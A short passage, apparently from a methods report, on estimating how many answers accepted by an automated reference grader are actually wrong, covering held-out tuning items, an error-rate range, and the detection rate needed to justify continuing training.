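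The sample also has to exclude answers used to tune the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 items used to adjust it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

When careful checks are too expensive, the developer can report a range. For example, if the reference marks 7% of the audited accepted answers as wrong, detects between 30% and 70% of wrong answers, and rejects at most 3% of correct ones, then between 6% and 23% of accepted answers are actually wrong, before allowing for sampling error. This range may be too wide to show whether precision has changed, but the developer can still calculate how poor the reference would have to be to change a decision. If training should stop once 15% of accepted answers are wrong, and the reference rejects no correct ones, an audit result of 7% supports continuing only if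 the reference detects more than 47% of the errors.
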